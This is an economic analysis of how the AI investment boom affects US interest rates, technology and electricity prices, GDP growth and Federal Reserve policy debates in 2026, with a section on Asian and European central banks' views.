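AI might also raise interest rates by making people expect faster growth. Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has argued that expected rapid growth explains high real interest rates (rates after inflation). Chinn doubts this in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026). Simple economic models predict such a link, but a chart he reproduces from a 2016 study suggests it may not have held in the past. Rangvid also rejects higher expected growth as an explanation for the rise in rates since 2023.

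Baker's alternative overlaps with the AI explanation. If investors expect a higher policy rate because AI spending is overheating the economy, AI is still partly responsible. In 2025, Dutta described one way this could happen, in which AI announcements lift share prices and the Federal Reserve may then set rates higher than it otherwise would. Separating these causes would require knowing why investors changed their expectations, which can't be determined from market prices alone.

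AI probably accounts for some of the increase in interest rates in 2026 and much less of the rise since 2022. It may account for most of the past year's increase, but this is unproven. In *Interest rates and Budget Deficits* (mainly macro, 2026), Simon Wren-Lewis lists AI as one of several possible influences and agrees with another commentator that the range of explanations shows how little economists know. If AI caused half of the rise in mortgage rates since February, it would account for about $215 of the extra $431 a month that Krugman cites.

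AI investment has kept growing despite high interest rates, but Chinn expects it to become more sensitive to them, "perhaps dramatically," as hyperscalers borrow more of the money they invest. Until then, higher rates mainly affect home buyers and other borrowers.

### Computer, chip and electricity prices

Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annualized 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker, or about 3.1 percent over the quarter. They had been falling for decades before the AI boom. Baker attributes the increase to demand for chips and related technology. Tariffs are a weaker explanation here than for most goods, because most AI-related imports are exempt.

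Higher prices mean that a dollar of AI investment buys less equipment. Melissa Otto's forecast of a 52 percent rise in technology companies' capital expenditure in 2027 doesn't adjust for this. If prices for everything they buy rose 13.1 percent, the real increase would be about 34 percent. Prices for land, buildings and some equipment will probably rise less, so 34 percent is close to a worst case. Still, forecasts based on company budgets could easily overstate AI's future contribution to growth.

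Buyers of phones, laptops and game consoles also pay more, because manufacturers of these devices have to compete with AI data centers for memory chips. Federal Reserve staff said higher prices for technology-related consumer goods, linked to the AI buildout, were one reason inflation was higher in August than a year earlier. They also cited tariffs and the effect of geopolitical events on energy and other costs. Fed officials disagree about whether such price rises call for higher interest rates.

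Computers are too small a part of the economy to explain much of total inflation directly. Companies' purchases of them are about 1.2 percent of GDP, so a 13.1 percent rise in their price adds roughly 0.15 percentage points to the overall price of what American households, businesses and governments buy. That overall price rose at an annualized 3.0 percent in the third quarter, according to BEA's first estimate. The 0.15 points exclude computers that households buy and any increase in the price of other goods that contain chips.

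Data centers can also raise electricity prices, by increasing demand for existing power and by requiring new plants and lines whose cost utilities may pass on to all customers. This effect is hard to see in national inflation data in 2026 because the Iran war has also pushed up energy costs. It should be strongest near large groups of data centers, so comparing regions would be a better test than the national average. Higher bills leave households with less to spend on other things, but most of the money goes to American utilities and their suppliers, which limits the effect on GDP.

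### Rough estimates of growth without AI

In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens guesses that AI investment and the wealth effect together add a bit under one percentage point to GDP growth, and that the wealth effect is probably the larger of the two. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed about a third of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to the end of 2025 to the two combined. In that estimate, AI investment accounted for nearly a fifth of growth, or about 0.4 points, which leaves roughly 0.3 points for the wealth effect.

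These totals count only extra spending, so any other spending it crowds out must be subtracted. The next table does this under three sets of assumptions, in percentage points of annual growth.

| Effect on growth | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment, after imports | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Spending from AI-related share gains | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Housing and other investment lost | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
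| Total | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In the first row, 0.4 is the Bank of Italy average and 0.6 is the average from Federal Reserve staff. For share gains, the low case uses Goldman's wealth effect and the middle case uses the French one, and both assume AI is responsible for half of the gains. The high case attributes the entire French estimate to AI.

The third row is the most speculative. The middle case assumes that without AI, housing investment would have grown four percentage points faster each year and other business investment one point faster. The low case doubles both figures. The high case assumes housing investment would have grown two points faster and other business investment would have been the same.

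GDP growth averaged about 2 percent over the five quarters to early 2026 that the Federal Reserve staff estimates cover. Without AI, it would have been about 1.4 percent in the middle case, 2 percent in the low case, where AI added least to growth, and 0.8 percent in the high case, where it added most. The low and high cases are each correct only if every assumption is off in the same direction, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle case.

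An important weakness of adding up separate effects like this is that they depend on each other and on the Federal Reserve. A simulation of the whole economy could hold AI investment at its earlier trend and let share prices, wages and interest rates adjust, but the result would still depend heavily on how the Fed behaved. Total growth would not have been much different if lower rates had replaced most of the lost demand, but it would have been noticeably weaker if the Fed had been slow to cut rates or if cheaper loans had done little to revive home building.

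## What the Federal Reserve says about growth, inflation and interest rates

In late 2025 the Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates, and its chair talked about AI mainly as a source of growth. By November 2026 the Fed had raised rates once, almost all officials thought further rises would likely be appropriate, and many blamed AI spending for some of the price increases. Officials still expect AI to make the economy more productive, but they disagree about how soon that will help lower inflation and what interest rates should be until then.

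### Powell's view in late 2025

On October 29, 2025, the Fed cut its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. At the press conference that followed, Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair until May 2026, described spending on data centers and their equipment as one of the big sources of growth. Asked about the dot-com boom, he said the highly valued companies of 2025 had real earnings, while many dot-com companies had been closer to ideas than businesses. He also doubted that data center spending was especially sensitive to interest rates, because companies based it on long-run judgments about the technology.

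A company that buys servers out of its profits doesn't need a loan, so a small change in interest rates has little effect on its plans. It follows that Powell didn't think the Fed's rate cuts were adding to the AI investment boom. The Fed was cutting because hiring had weakened, and extra demand from AI was welcome in a weak economy. When it cut again in December, to a range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent, Powell gave AI spending as one reason officials expected faster growth in 2026.

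In 2026, the effect of AI companies' orders on chip and copper prices became a more immediate problem for the Fed than the risk that those companies would collapse. Strong earnings reduce that risk, but they don't stop the orders from pushing up prices.

### What "several" and "many" mean

Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from the minutes of FOMC meetings, which don't name the officials who took each position. "Participants" are all nineteen people who take part in a full meeting, and "members" are the twelve who vote. The minutes use words such as "several" and "many," rather than numbers, to describe how many participants made a point. Comparing these words with each other and with the votes gives a rough scale of how many people each word refers to.

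| Wording | Rough number out of 19 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "A couple" | 2 | Ordinary meaning |
| "A few" | about 3 | The April 2026 minutes use it for part of a group they call "several" |
| "Several," "some" | 4 or more, but less than half | In July, "several" wanted a rate rise, three members voted for one, and "a few" of the group gave an extra reason |
| "Many" | up to 9 | In June, "many" and "many other" participants were in opposite camps |
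| "A majority," "most" | 10 or more | Ordinary meaning |
| "Almost all," "vast majority" | close to 19 | Ordinary meaning |

Words like "several" and "most" indicate how many participants made a point, not how many agree with it. If "several" participants say that AI is raising prices, the others may disagree or have talked about something else. The groups can also overlap. In June, "most" participants discussed scenarios in which inflation would soon fall, and "most" discussed scenarios in which it would stay high, so at least one person did both.

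The staff's review and forecast are separate, and participants are free to disagree with them.

### The hope that productivity would lower inflation

In the Federal Reserve's January 2026 minutes, some officials expected an AI productivity boom to bring inflation down, while others worried about the financial risks of AI investment. BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split* calls the first view "a dose of AI-optimism." The Fed left its policy rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran, the two members who voted against the decision, wanted a cut.

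The optimists' argument runs through labor costs:

growth in labor cost per unit of output ≈ wage growth − productivity growth

Average hourly earnings rose 3.5 percent in the year to March 2026. If productivity (output per hour of work) grows 2 percent a year, labor cost per unit of output rises about 1.5 percent, which is compatible with the Fed's 2 percent inflation target. If AI adds another half a percentage point to productivity growth, labor cost per unit rises only 1 percent. Inflation then falls if companies pass the saving on to customers and demand grows more slowly than the economy's new capacity.

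Some officials were already questioning whether this would mean lower interest rates. In February, Fed governor Michael Barr said he thought the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates," according to Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026). Vice Chair Philip Jefferson had made a related argument earlier that month. The objection is that a more productive economy may need higher rates, even if AI lowers inflation.

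In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for April, several participants expected faster productivity growth to put downward pressure on inflation, while several expected AI investment to raise costs for a range of industries. Software prices were already contributing meaningfully to the rise in core inflation (which leaves out energy and many food prices), but a few participants doubted that software prices were a good guide to future overall inflation.

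In April, Federal Reserve staff attributed the faster rise in core goods prices largely to tariffs. They hadn't yet named AI as a cause of higher inflation, and mentioned only some "emergent price pressures in a few categories" that seemed unrelated to tariffs or energy.

### Growth above potential

The Federal Reserve's tone changed in its June minutes, in which the staff attributed the rise in inflation over the past year to tariffs, the war in the Middle East and "the surge in demand related to the AI buildout." They also raised their inflation forecast for 2026 and 2027, partly because of AI's effect on consumer prices.

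Most participants warned that if the economy grew faster than potential output, partly because of AI investment, inflation could become more persistent. Potential output is what the economy can produce without straining its workers and equipment. When spending grows faster than potential output for long enough, companies run short of workers and equipment, and wages and prices rise more quickly. Many participants also expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity.

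The participants and the staff differed somewhat on this point. The staff forecast that GDP would grow at about the same pace as potential output in 2026 and only slightly faster in the next two years. In that forecast, AI demand was raising some prices without yet pushing the whole economy beyond its capacity. Nobody can observe potential output directly, and AI makes it harder to estimate because data centers strain the economy now but are supposed to expand its capacity later.

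In June, some participants repeated the productivity argument but said the effect on inflation would take time. Some also expected AI investment to raise productivity growth in the coming years, but cautioned that it would boost demand first. This position is more cautious than January's, although the belief about the technology is the same.

The officials were also divided on rates. Many thought the right policy rate for the end of 2026 was within or slightly below the existing range, and many others thought it was above that range. All twelve members nevertheless voted to hold rates steady. Their policy statement no longer included language suggesting that the next move would be a cut. The June and July statements don't mention AI by name, saying only that "productivity growth and capital investment are strong."

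In July, participants split over how far AI's effect on prices had spread. The Federal Reserve's minutes for the meeting describe these views:

- Several participants thought the effect on consumer prices had so far been limited to a few categories.
- Several others thought AI investment was already raising prices more broadly by adding to total demand, or would do so fairly soon.
- A few thought it was too early to tell.

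The right path for interest rates depends heavily on whether AI investment raises prices once or keeps pushing them up. If AI companies buy so many memory chips that phones become 10 percent more expensive and then stay at that price, inflation rises for a year and then falls back on its own. A central bank can usually wait for that to pass. But if data centers are adding to demand for workers and materials across the economy, prices will keep rising until demand slows or capacity grows, and waiting makes the problem worse.

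Labor market evidence gave more support to the limited view. Several participants reported strong demand and notable wage increases for electricians, machinists and engineers in sectors connected to AI, but some called overall wage growth moderate and consistent with inflation returning to 2 percent. A few thought wage growth might accelerate.

Several participants favored a rate rise in July. The three who could vote, Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed, Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed and Lorie Logan of the Dallas Fed, voted for one. Those in favor argued that price increases were broad, and a few added that acting early might avoid a steeper and more damaging series of rises later. The other nine members voted to wait.

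### The September rise and the October pause

In September, Federal Reserve staff still listed AI among the causes of inflation but described its role more narrowly. In June and July they had blamed a surge in demand related to AI, while in the September minutes they cited higher prices for technology-related consumer goods. The new wording fits the view that AI is raising certain prices better than the view that it is overheating the economy, though the staff may not have meant to signal a change of mind. They did not estimate AI's share of inflation in any of the three accounts.

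The Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point at that meeting, its first rise since 2023. The vote was unanimous, but participants had different reasons for it. According to Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026), some wanted to keep energy and other price shocks from spreading to the rest of the economy, while others wanted to guard against inflation driven by demand. Many described higher rates as insurance against stronger-than-expected demand or more supply shocks. A couple thought the neutral rate, which neither speeds up nor slows the economy, had risen, so the policy rate had to rise just to keep up.

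It is hard to say how much AI had to do with the decision, because it fits under several of these headings. Someone worried about strong demand would count data center spending as part of that demand, along with consumer spending and the government budget. Energy prices and tariffs could have justified the insurance argument even without an AI boom.

| Meeting | Policy rate | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
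| January 2026 | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 2, for a cut |
| June 2026 | Held at 3.5–3.75% | None |
| July 2026 | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 3, for a rise |
| September 2026 | Raised to 3.75–4% | None |
| October 2026 | Held at 3.75–4% | 2, for a rise |

The September rise returned the policy rate to its level after Powell's press conference eleven months earlier. The Fed paused in October. Jobs and inflation figures had been weaker than expected, and the FOMC said in its statement that "the accumulation of more information" would help it decide, according to the accounting firm EY. Hammack again voted for a rise, as did Fed governor Lisa Cook, in her first dissent since joining the board in 2022.

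Officials remained worried despite the pause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, quotes the October minutes, in which almost all participants thought more rate rises "would likely be appropriate." Many said that demand for AI-related products was "continuing to strain supply and raise prices of technology-related consumer goods." Several saw price pressures spreading beyond the industries that data center construction affects directly.

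In April, some Fed participants blamed technology prices for inflation, and the staff had included AI among the possible causes since June, although Lichtenberg presents it as a new one. In June, "many" participants expected strong demand for AI infrastructure to keep up the pressure on technology and electricity prices. The October minutes stand out for the number of participants who commented on strained supply, but they are too vague to show that this number had grown.

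The October minutes also contain good evidence that AI isn't the main reason for raising rates. According to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026), the vast majority of participants worried that inflation could persist even if gas prices kept declining and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded. AI strengthens the case for a rise in December, but these participants would probably want higher rates even if data center spending leveled off.

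### Warsh and his colleagues

Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in May 2026, has been more optimistic about AI in public than most of the officials he leads. In July he called it a "paradigm shift" that would probably make the United States a "big winner in the medium-term" (The Pulse of NH, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely 'big winner' in AI race*, 2026). He had previously argued that AI could make the economy more efficient, allowing it to grow without worsening inflation, and that the Fed might then be able to lower rates (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026).

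Some investors took this to mean he would be slow to fight inflation. Eric Winograd, an economist at the investment firm AllianceBernstein, told clients in August that doubts about Warsh's willingness to use interest rates had helped push up long-term yields (Fortune, 2026). Winograd thought Warsh's speech at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference should ease those doubts, because Warsh described interest rates as the Fed's primary tool.

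Warsh's position in the autumn was closer to his colleagues' than this reputation suggests. In October he told a conference in Bangkok that central bankers had to recognize AI spending as a "shock." He added that it was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side," as quoted in ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). Participants had described the same order of events in June. He also voted for the rate rise in September and promised to deliver stable prices.

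An invented example shows how both sides can be right about AI at different times. The figures are percentages of GDP, and AI investment levels off after the second year.

| Year | AI's addition to demand | AI's addition to capacity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

In the table, AI pushes prices up for the first three years, though the pressure eases in the third, and pushes them down in the fourth. The yearly increase of 0.6 in demand is close to the Fed staff estimate of AI's contribution to growth after subtracting imports. The capacity figures are guesses, and real estimates would settle much of the argument. If companies keep increasing their investment every year, as the largest ones plan to do in 2027, demand could stay ahead of capacity for longer than the table shows.

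A rate change takes months or more to affect spending, so a rise in December 2026 would have much of its effect in 2027 and 2028. If AI's productivity gains arrive by then, the Fed will have slowed an economy in which inflation was already falling. If the Fed instead waits for gains that don't arrive by then, inflation will stay above target even longer than the five years so far.

In *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026), a speech on November 16 at a San Francisco conference on productivity and jobs, Warsh discussed the risks of AI more fully and described three possible paths for the economy. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) notes that he meant them as illustrations, not forecasts.

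| Scenario | Growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad gains | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| Displacement | Above its long-run average | Unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment, because automation replaces workers who can't easily move to other jobs |
| Disappointment | Slows after expected returns on AI and share prices fall | A more notable rise in unemployment |

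Warsh said that Fed staff had begun to evaluate scenarios for AI's effects. He gave no probabilities for his three scenarios, and none of them is about AI raising prices. Rugaber points out that he didn't mention inflation in the speech, although new data the week before had shown it accelerating. The omission may mean less than it seems to, because Warsh was opening a conference on productivity and has a policy of not hinting at future rate decisions. But he also left out the demand shock he had described in Bangkok a month earlier.

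President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence," so Warsh's November speech refers to "SI." The term covers ordinary data centers and chatbots, and doesn't mean that the Fed thinks machines have surpassed people. The September minutes still use "artificial intelligence," so anyone searching the Fed's texts for these views will need both terms.

Several of Warsh's colleagues were much more concerned about inflation that month. Rugaber reports that they blamed data centers for sharply raising demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Christopher Waller, who had voted for a cut in January, was one of the strongest supporters of higher rates by November. In an interview on November 18, he said that inflation was "headed in the wrong direction" and spreading to more goods and services. Core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5 percent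 over the previous three months.

Reports differ on how large a rate rise Waller wanted in December. Lichtenberg writes that he was leaning toward a quarter point but thought the Fed should consider half a point if inflation was high. ABC News reports that he supported the half-point rise and that perhaps one other official was willing to consider it. He also thought that lowering inflation might take several further rises, more than the two many economists expected.

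Waller is reportedly worried that businesses have become comfortable passing on their costs and believe customers will accept price increases of about 3 percent. If companies come to treat 3 percent as normal, inflation could continue after its original causes have gone. It would then matter less whether inflation started with oil, tariffs or memory chips, so his argument doesn't rest on AI.

### What each view means for interest rates

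A simple formula helps to show where the officials' arguments lead. The economist John Taylor proposed it in 1993 as a description of how the Fed sets rates:

policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral rate here is measured after inflation, and the output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below potential. The Fed doesn't follow this rule mechanically. All the changes in the next table are invented and in percentage points.

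| What AI does | Neutral rate | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity lowers inflation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| The same, but companies also want to invest more | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Later, with inflation back at its usual level | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Demand arrives before supply | 0 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Share prices and spending fall | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.75 |

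The top row shows the argument for rate cuts that Warsh made before the autumn, and the next two rows show what Jefferson's argument adds. Jefferson said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates by making companies want to invest more, which would increase their demand for funding. On these numbers, a productivity boom lowers the policy rate at first and raises it in the long run. So even if Warsh turns out to be right about inflation, his optimism about productivity is not a reason to expect permanently low rates.

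There is also a version of this argument that runs through households. In a standard model of economic growth,

neutral rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption per person

where θ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. If they expect to be richer, they want to borrow against that future or save less, and interest rates have to rise to persuade enough of them to save. With θ equal to 1, half a point of extra growth raises the neutral rate by half a point. Menzie Chinn's doubts about whether faster growth really raised rates in the past apply here, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

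AI investment may also be replacing other investment. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, Horwich (2026) argues that data centers push rates up but that lower housing investment was offsetting this for the time being. If so, total demand for funding has risen less than the AI boom suggests, and the neutral rate may not have moved much yet. He adds that spending from stock market gains is also pushing rates up, and that AI could lower inflation, though this effect is not yet evident.

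Officials who agree about AI can still disagree about whether rates are high or low. Before the September rise, the middle of the policy range was about 3.6 percent. Subtracting the 3.4 percent core inflation that the staff estimated for August gives a real rate of about 0.2 percent, which hardly looks restrictive. Subtracting the 2 percent inflation that investors expected in the long run gives 1.6 percent. In September, several participants described the policy rate as not restrictive, or only mildly so. If an estimate of the neutral rate is half a point too low, a policy rate that stimulates the economy could easily seem to restrain it.

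Warsh's displacement scenario, in which output grows quickly while unemployment rises, is the hardest to translate into a policy rate, so it is not in the table. Lower rates would help if displaced workers were unemployed because companies had too few customers. They would do much less for a bookkeeper whose occupation has shrunk, and could raise inflation before that person found other work. The Fed would have to judge how much of the unemployment lower rates could reduce, with few past examples to go on.

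### Whether higher rates can restrain AI spending

Paul Donovan, chief economist of UBS Global Wealth Management, objects that the Fed can do little about the causes of this inflation. In comments that Lichtenberg quotes, he says the Fed can't influence oil prices and calls AI demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach." He argues that to offset these causes, the Fed would have to create "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates. Those are mostly households with mortgages, car loans or credit card debt, and small businesses.

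The economics of a data center support him. Based on figures from Carpinelli and colleagues, a server rack costs $4.5 million to deploy and earns at least $6.6 million a year in rent. If the owner borrows the entire cost, a one-point rise in the interest rate adds $45,000 a year in interest, less than 1 percent of the rent. A company that needs three years to recover its costs, as Amazon's results suggest, is more exposed, but it still earns about $33 a year for each $100 invested, and the higher rate costs it $1. A quarter-point rise matters far less to such a company than whether its customers keep buying.

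Powell held a similar view in 2025. AI investment has continued to grow since rates rose, but this is a weak test of that view because the Fed raised rates only in September and companies had already ordered much of the equipment they installed in the autumn. But long-term borrowing costs had been rising for longer, and the largest companies still increased their spending plans.

Fed documents also support Donovan's view of who feels higher rates most. In June and July, before the rate rise, staff described financing conditions as generally accommodative for larger businesses but somewhat restrictive for many small businesses and households. Home sales had already weakened by November as mortgage rates rose.

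Interest rates could still affect AI spending in less direct ways. Some builders have weaker finances than Amazon or Microsoft, and the staff noted in April that companies with low credit ratings were issuing more bonds to pay for AI projects. An owner who borrows everything at 7 percent and has to replace the servers after four years has much less room for higher costs:

| Four years, per $100 of servers | $ |
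|---|---|
| Earnings after operating costs, at $33 a year | 132 |
| Repaying the loan | −100 |
| Interest at 7 percent, repaying a quarter of the loan each year | −17.5 |
| Profit | 14.5 |
| Profit if the interest rate is 8 percent | 12 |

Here a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates cuts profit by about a sixth. Some marginal projects would no longer be worth building, nor would others if rents also fell. This fits Chinn's expectation that AI investment will become more sensitive to interest rates as companies borrow more.

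Higher interest rates also work through share prices. They make future profits less valuable today, which tends to lower the share prices of companies expected to earn most of their profits in the future. Lower share prices make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money by selling shares, a source of funding that the Fed's market staff expected to grow in 2026. They also reduce the extra consumption that comes from rising wealth. But the Fed can't control how far share prices fall, and a large drop would bring about Warsh's third scenario.

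Donovan's objection is weaker for total demand, because the Fed can lower inflation caused by too much demand without reducing AI spending itself. If fewer families buy new homes, builders need fewer electricians and materials, which leaves more for data centers. But to offset AI's contribution to demand through housing alone, housing investment would have to fall by about 15 percent in a year, several times its recent rate of decline. AI adds about 0.6 percent of GDP to demand each year after subtracting imports, and housing investment is about 4 percent of GDP.

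That figure is an upper limit for most purposes, because part of the reduction in demand would fall on consumer spending and other investment, and the Fed needs to remove only the demand that exceeds the economy's capacity. "Near-recessionary" is therefore too strong a description of what the whole economy would need, but it could prove fair for home building.

Higher interest rates are least effective against shortages of particular products. Slowing the American housing market doesn't increase the supply of memory chips, and chip makers sell to data centers all over the world. If AI's effect on inflation is mainly to make phones and computers more expensive, as several participants thought in July, raising rates would offset this by lowering other prices, but wouldn't fix the shortage. The strongest reason to raise rates anyway is the one Waller gives, to keep businesses from making a habit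 of larger price increases. That could work even if no data centers were canceled, though households and small firms would still bear most of the burden.

Local politics may slow data center construction more directly than the Fed can. Measures restricting data centers passed in 44 places in the November elections, according to a count Lichtenberg cites. Companies can move some projects elsewhere, so the effect on national spending could be small. If it is large, it will reduce demand for builders and equipment, but it will also delay the extra computing capacity that the productivity argument depends on. The Fed's first meeting since those votes is on December 8 and 9, and in mid-November investors put the odds of a rate rise at that meeting at about 95 percent.

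## What central banks outside the United States say

The central banks of South Korea and Taiwan repeatedly raised their growth forecasts for 2026, largely because of demand for the chips and servers that go into AI data centers. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England see a smaller benefit, which they haven't quantified, and worry more about what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI.

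### Chip and server exporters

These are the two Asian banks' successive forecasts of GDP growth in 2026.

| Date of forecast | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | 1.8% | 3.67% |
| February–March 2026 | 2.0% | 7.28% |
| May–June 2026 | 2.6% | 9.45% |
| August 2026 | 3.3% | |

In 2025, the Bank of Korea raised its forecast for 2026 growth to 1.8 percent, according to The Korea Times' *BOK raises 2026 growth outlook to 1.8% as exports show strength* (2025). The bank said at the time that growth would be 1.4 percent without IT manufacturing, according to iTiger's *Bank of Korea Forecasts Semiconductor Boom*, so the industry accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the forecast. Chips were already supporting Korean trade in October 2025, when total exports were 3.6 percent higher than a year earlier and chip exports were 25.4 percent higher. Exports of everything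 else must therefore have fallen by about 2.5 percent.

In February the Bank of Korea raised its growth forecast by 0.2 points, to 2.0 percent. Rhee Chang-yong, then its governor, estimated that exports and investment in production facilities had added 0.35 points, thanks to the chip boom and solid global growth (FnNews, 2026). Other changes must therefore have lowered the forecast by about 0.15 points. Rhee's estimate includes the effect of global growth, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI alone.

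The next two upgrades were bigger. In May the bank raised its 2026 growth forecast from 2 to 2.6 percent because it judged that strong chip exports outweighed the risks from the war in the Middle East, according to The Korea Times' *BOK lifts 2026 growth forecast to 2.6% from 2%* (2026). In August it raised the forecast to 3.3 percent, again because of chip exports, and its 2027 forecast from 2.1 to 2.9 percent (Business Today's *South Korea’s BOK Revises 2026 Growth Outlook Upward To 3.3%* (2026)). Korea's economy had grown 1.8 percent in the first quarter, or 7.4 percent at the annualized rate used in the United States, its fastest growth since 2020. Growth then slowed to 0.6 percent in the second quarter.

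If chips explained the whole forecast upgrade since November, IT manufacturing would account for about 1.9 of the 3.3 points. This is only a rough guide, because a recovery in consumer spending also raised the forecast and the war lowered it.

Taiwan's central bank raised its growth forecast by far more. Its December forecast, reported by Taipei Times (2025), was the most optimistic of any Taiwanese institution, and six months later the bank had raised it by 5.8 percentage points. The bank expected Taiwan to keep benefiting from the global AI boom, according to Focus Taiwan's *Central bank raises GDP growth forecast, leaves credit controls unchanged* (2026). Combined with the bank's estimate of 7.31 percent growth for 2025, the new forecast implies that Taiwan's economy would grow by about 17 percent in two years.

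Staff at the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) linked strong growth in Asia's high-tech exports to investment demand from the AI boom, according to the minutes of the bank's December 2025 meeting. In March, the bank's *Monetary Policy Decision of the Board Meeting (2026Q1)* (2026) also credited AI investment with helping to sustain moderate growth in the world economy.

Japan makes chips too, but the Bank of Japan reported a much smaller effect. In July it raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year to March 2027 from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, citing demand for AI-related products and fewer worries about obtaining crude oil, according to Adnkronos' *BOJ Keeps Policy Unchanged, Ups GDP Growth Outlook*. AI can therefore explain at most about 0.1 percentage point of growth beyond the bank's April forecast. That forecast may already have included a good deal of AI demand, though. In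 a May speech posted on the Bank for International Settlements' website, a Bank of Japan board member said the bank should monitor global IT demand alongside the war, and linked that demand to a surge in copper prices.

A forecast revision measures how much a forecaster's expectations changed, not how much AI contributed to growth. A central bank that foresaw the whole boom in 2025 would have had no reason to revise its forecasts in 2026. The Bank of Korea's calculation that excludes IT manufacturing comes closer to measuring AI's contribution, but it predates most of the upgrades.

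### The other side of US imports

Many of these exports are the imports that economists subtract when they estimate AI's contribution to US growth. In the earlier example of a $100 million data center, $60 million went to imported servers and added nothing to US GDP. Producing those servers adds to the GDP of other countries, but only part of it counts in the country that shipped them.

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells the servers. It buys $15 million of memory chips from South Korea and pays an American company $20 million for chip designs. The Korean chip maker buys $3 million of chemicals from Japan.

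| Invented example, $ million | Exports | Inputs from abroad | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| South Korea | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Japan | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| United States (chip design) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 98 | 38 | 60 |

Exports total $98 million because the memory chips, designs and chemicals count again as part of the finished servers, but GDP rises by only $60 million. Export figures therefore overstate how much AI adds to an exporter's economy, especially in a country that mainly assembles imported parts.

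The remaining $40 million spent on the data center goes to American construction, electrical work and software, and brings the addition to world GDP to $100 million. A gross estimate of AI investment overstates what the spending adds to US production, but is about right for what it adds to world production.

The boost also looks much bigger in a small economy. Federal Reserve staff subtracted an average of 0.31 percentage points a year from US growth for net imports of computers, which is about $90 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Taiwan's GDP was less than $1 trillion in 2025, so if a third of that $90 billion were production in Taiwan, it would add more than three points to Taiwanese growth. Taiwan also sells to other countries, so the AI boom probably adds more to its growth than its trade with the United States alone.

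Growth figures can also understate the benefit to exporters, because they leave out price changes. If a Korean company sells the same number of memory chips at twice the price, Korea's real GDP doesn't change, but its income from abroad rises. In November 2025 the Bank of Korea raised its 2026 growth forecast by only 0.2 percentage points, but it raised its forecast for the current account surplus (mostly exports minus imports) from $85 billion to $130 billion. The extra $45 billion is more than 2 percent of Korean GDP. Higher chip prices are probably one reason, though cheaper energy imports or higher earnings on foreign investments would have had the same effect.

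Korean and Japanese borrowers face higher interest rates despite strong exports. The Bank of Korea raised its policy rate from 2.5 percent in May to 3 percent in August, while forecasting inflation of 2.7 percent for the year. The Bank of Japan raised its rate in June to about 1 percent, a level it last set 31 years earlier. Energy prices gave both banks a reason to raise rates even without AI, but an economy with booming exports can bear higher rates more easily.

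### The euro area and Britain

The ECB thinks AI has helped the euro area mostly by keeping people optimistic. In the foreword to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić says the economy has coped well with the energy shock partly because governments released oil from their reserves and partly because hopes that AI would raise productivity supported financial markets, investment and world growth. The euro area grew 0.4 percent in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). That is about 1.6 percent annualized, compared with 4.3 percent in the United States.

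Optimism of this kind is hard to measure and can disappear quickly. The euro area's accounts have no equivalent of Taiwan's server exports. A German company benefits from AI if it borrows cheaply because investors are optimistic, or if it sells more machinery to a growing American economy, but it doesn't appear in any AI category.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in a lecture in Zurich on November 9 that AI investment helped explain why the UK economy had done better than expected, particularly in business services, but he didn't estimate how much it had contributed (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026)). Business services are a plausible place to find an effect because Britain exports a lot of legal, financial and technical advice and makes few servers.

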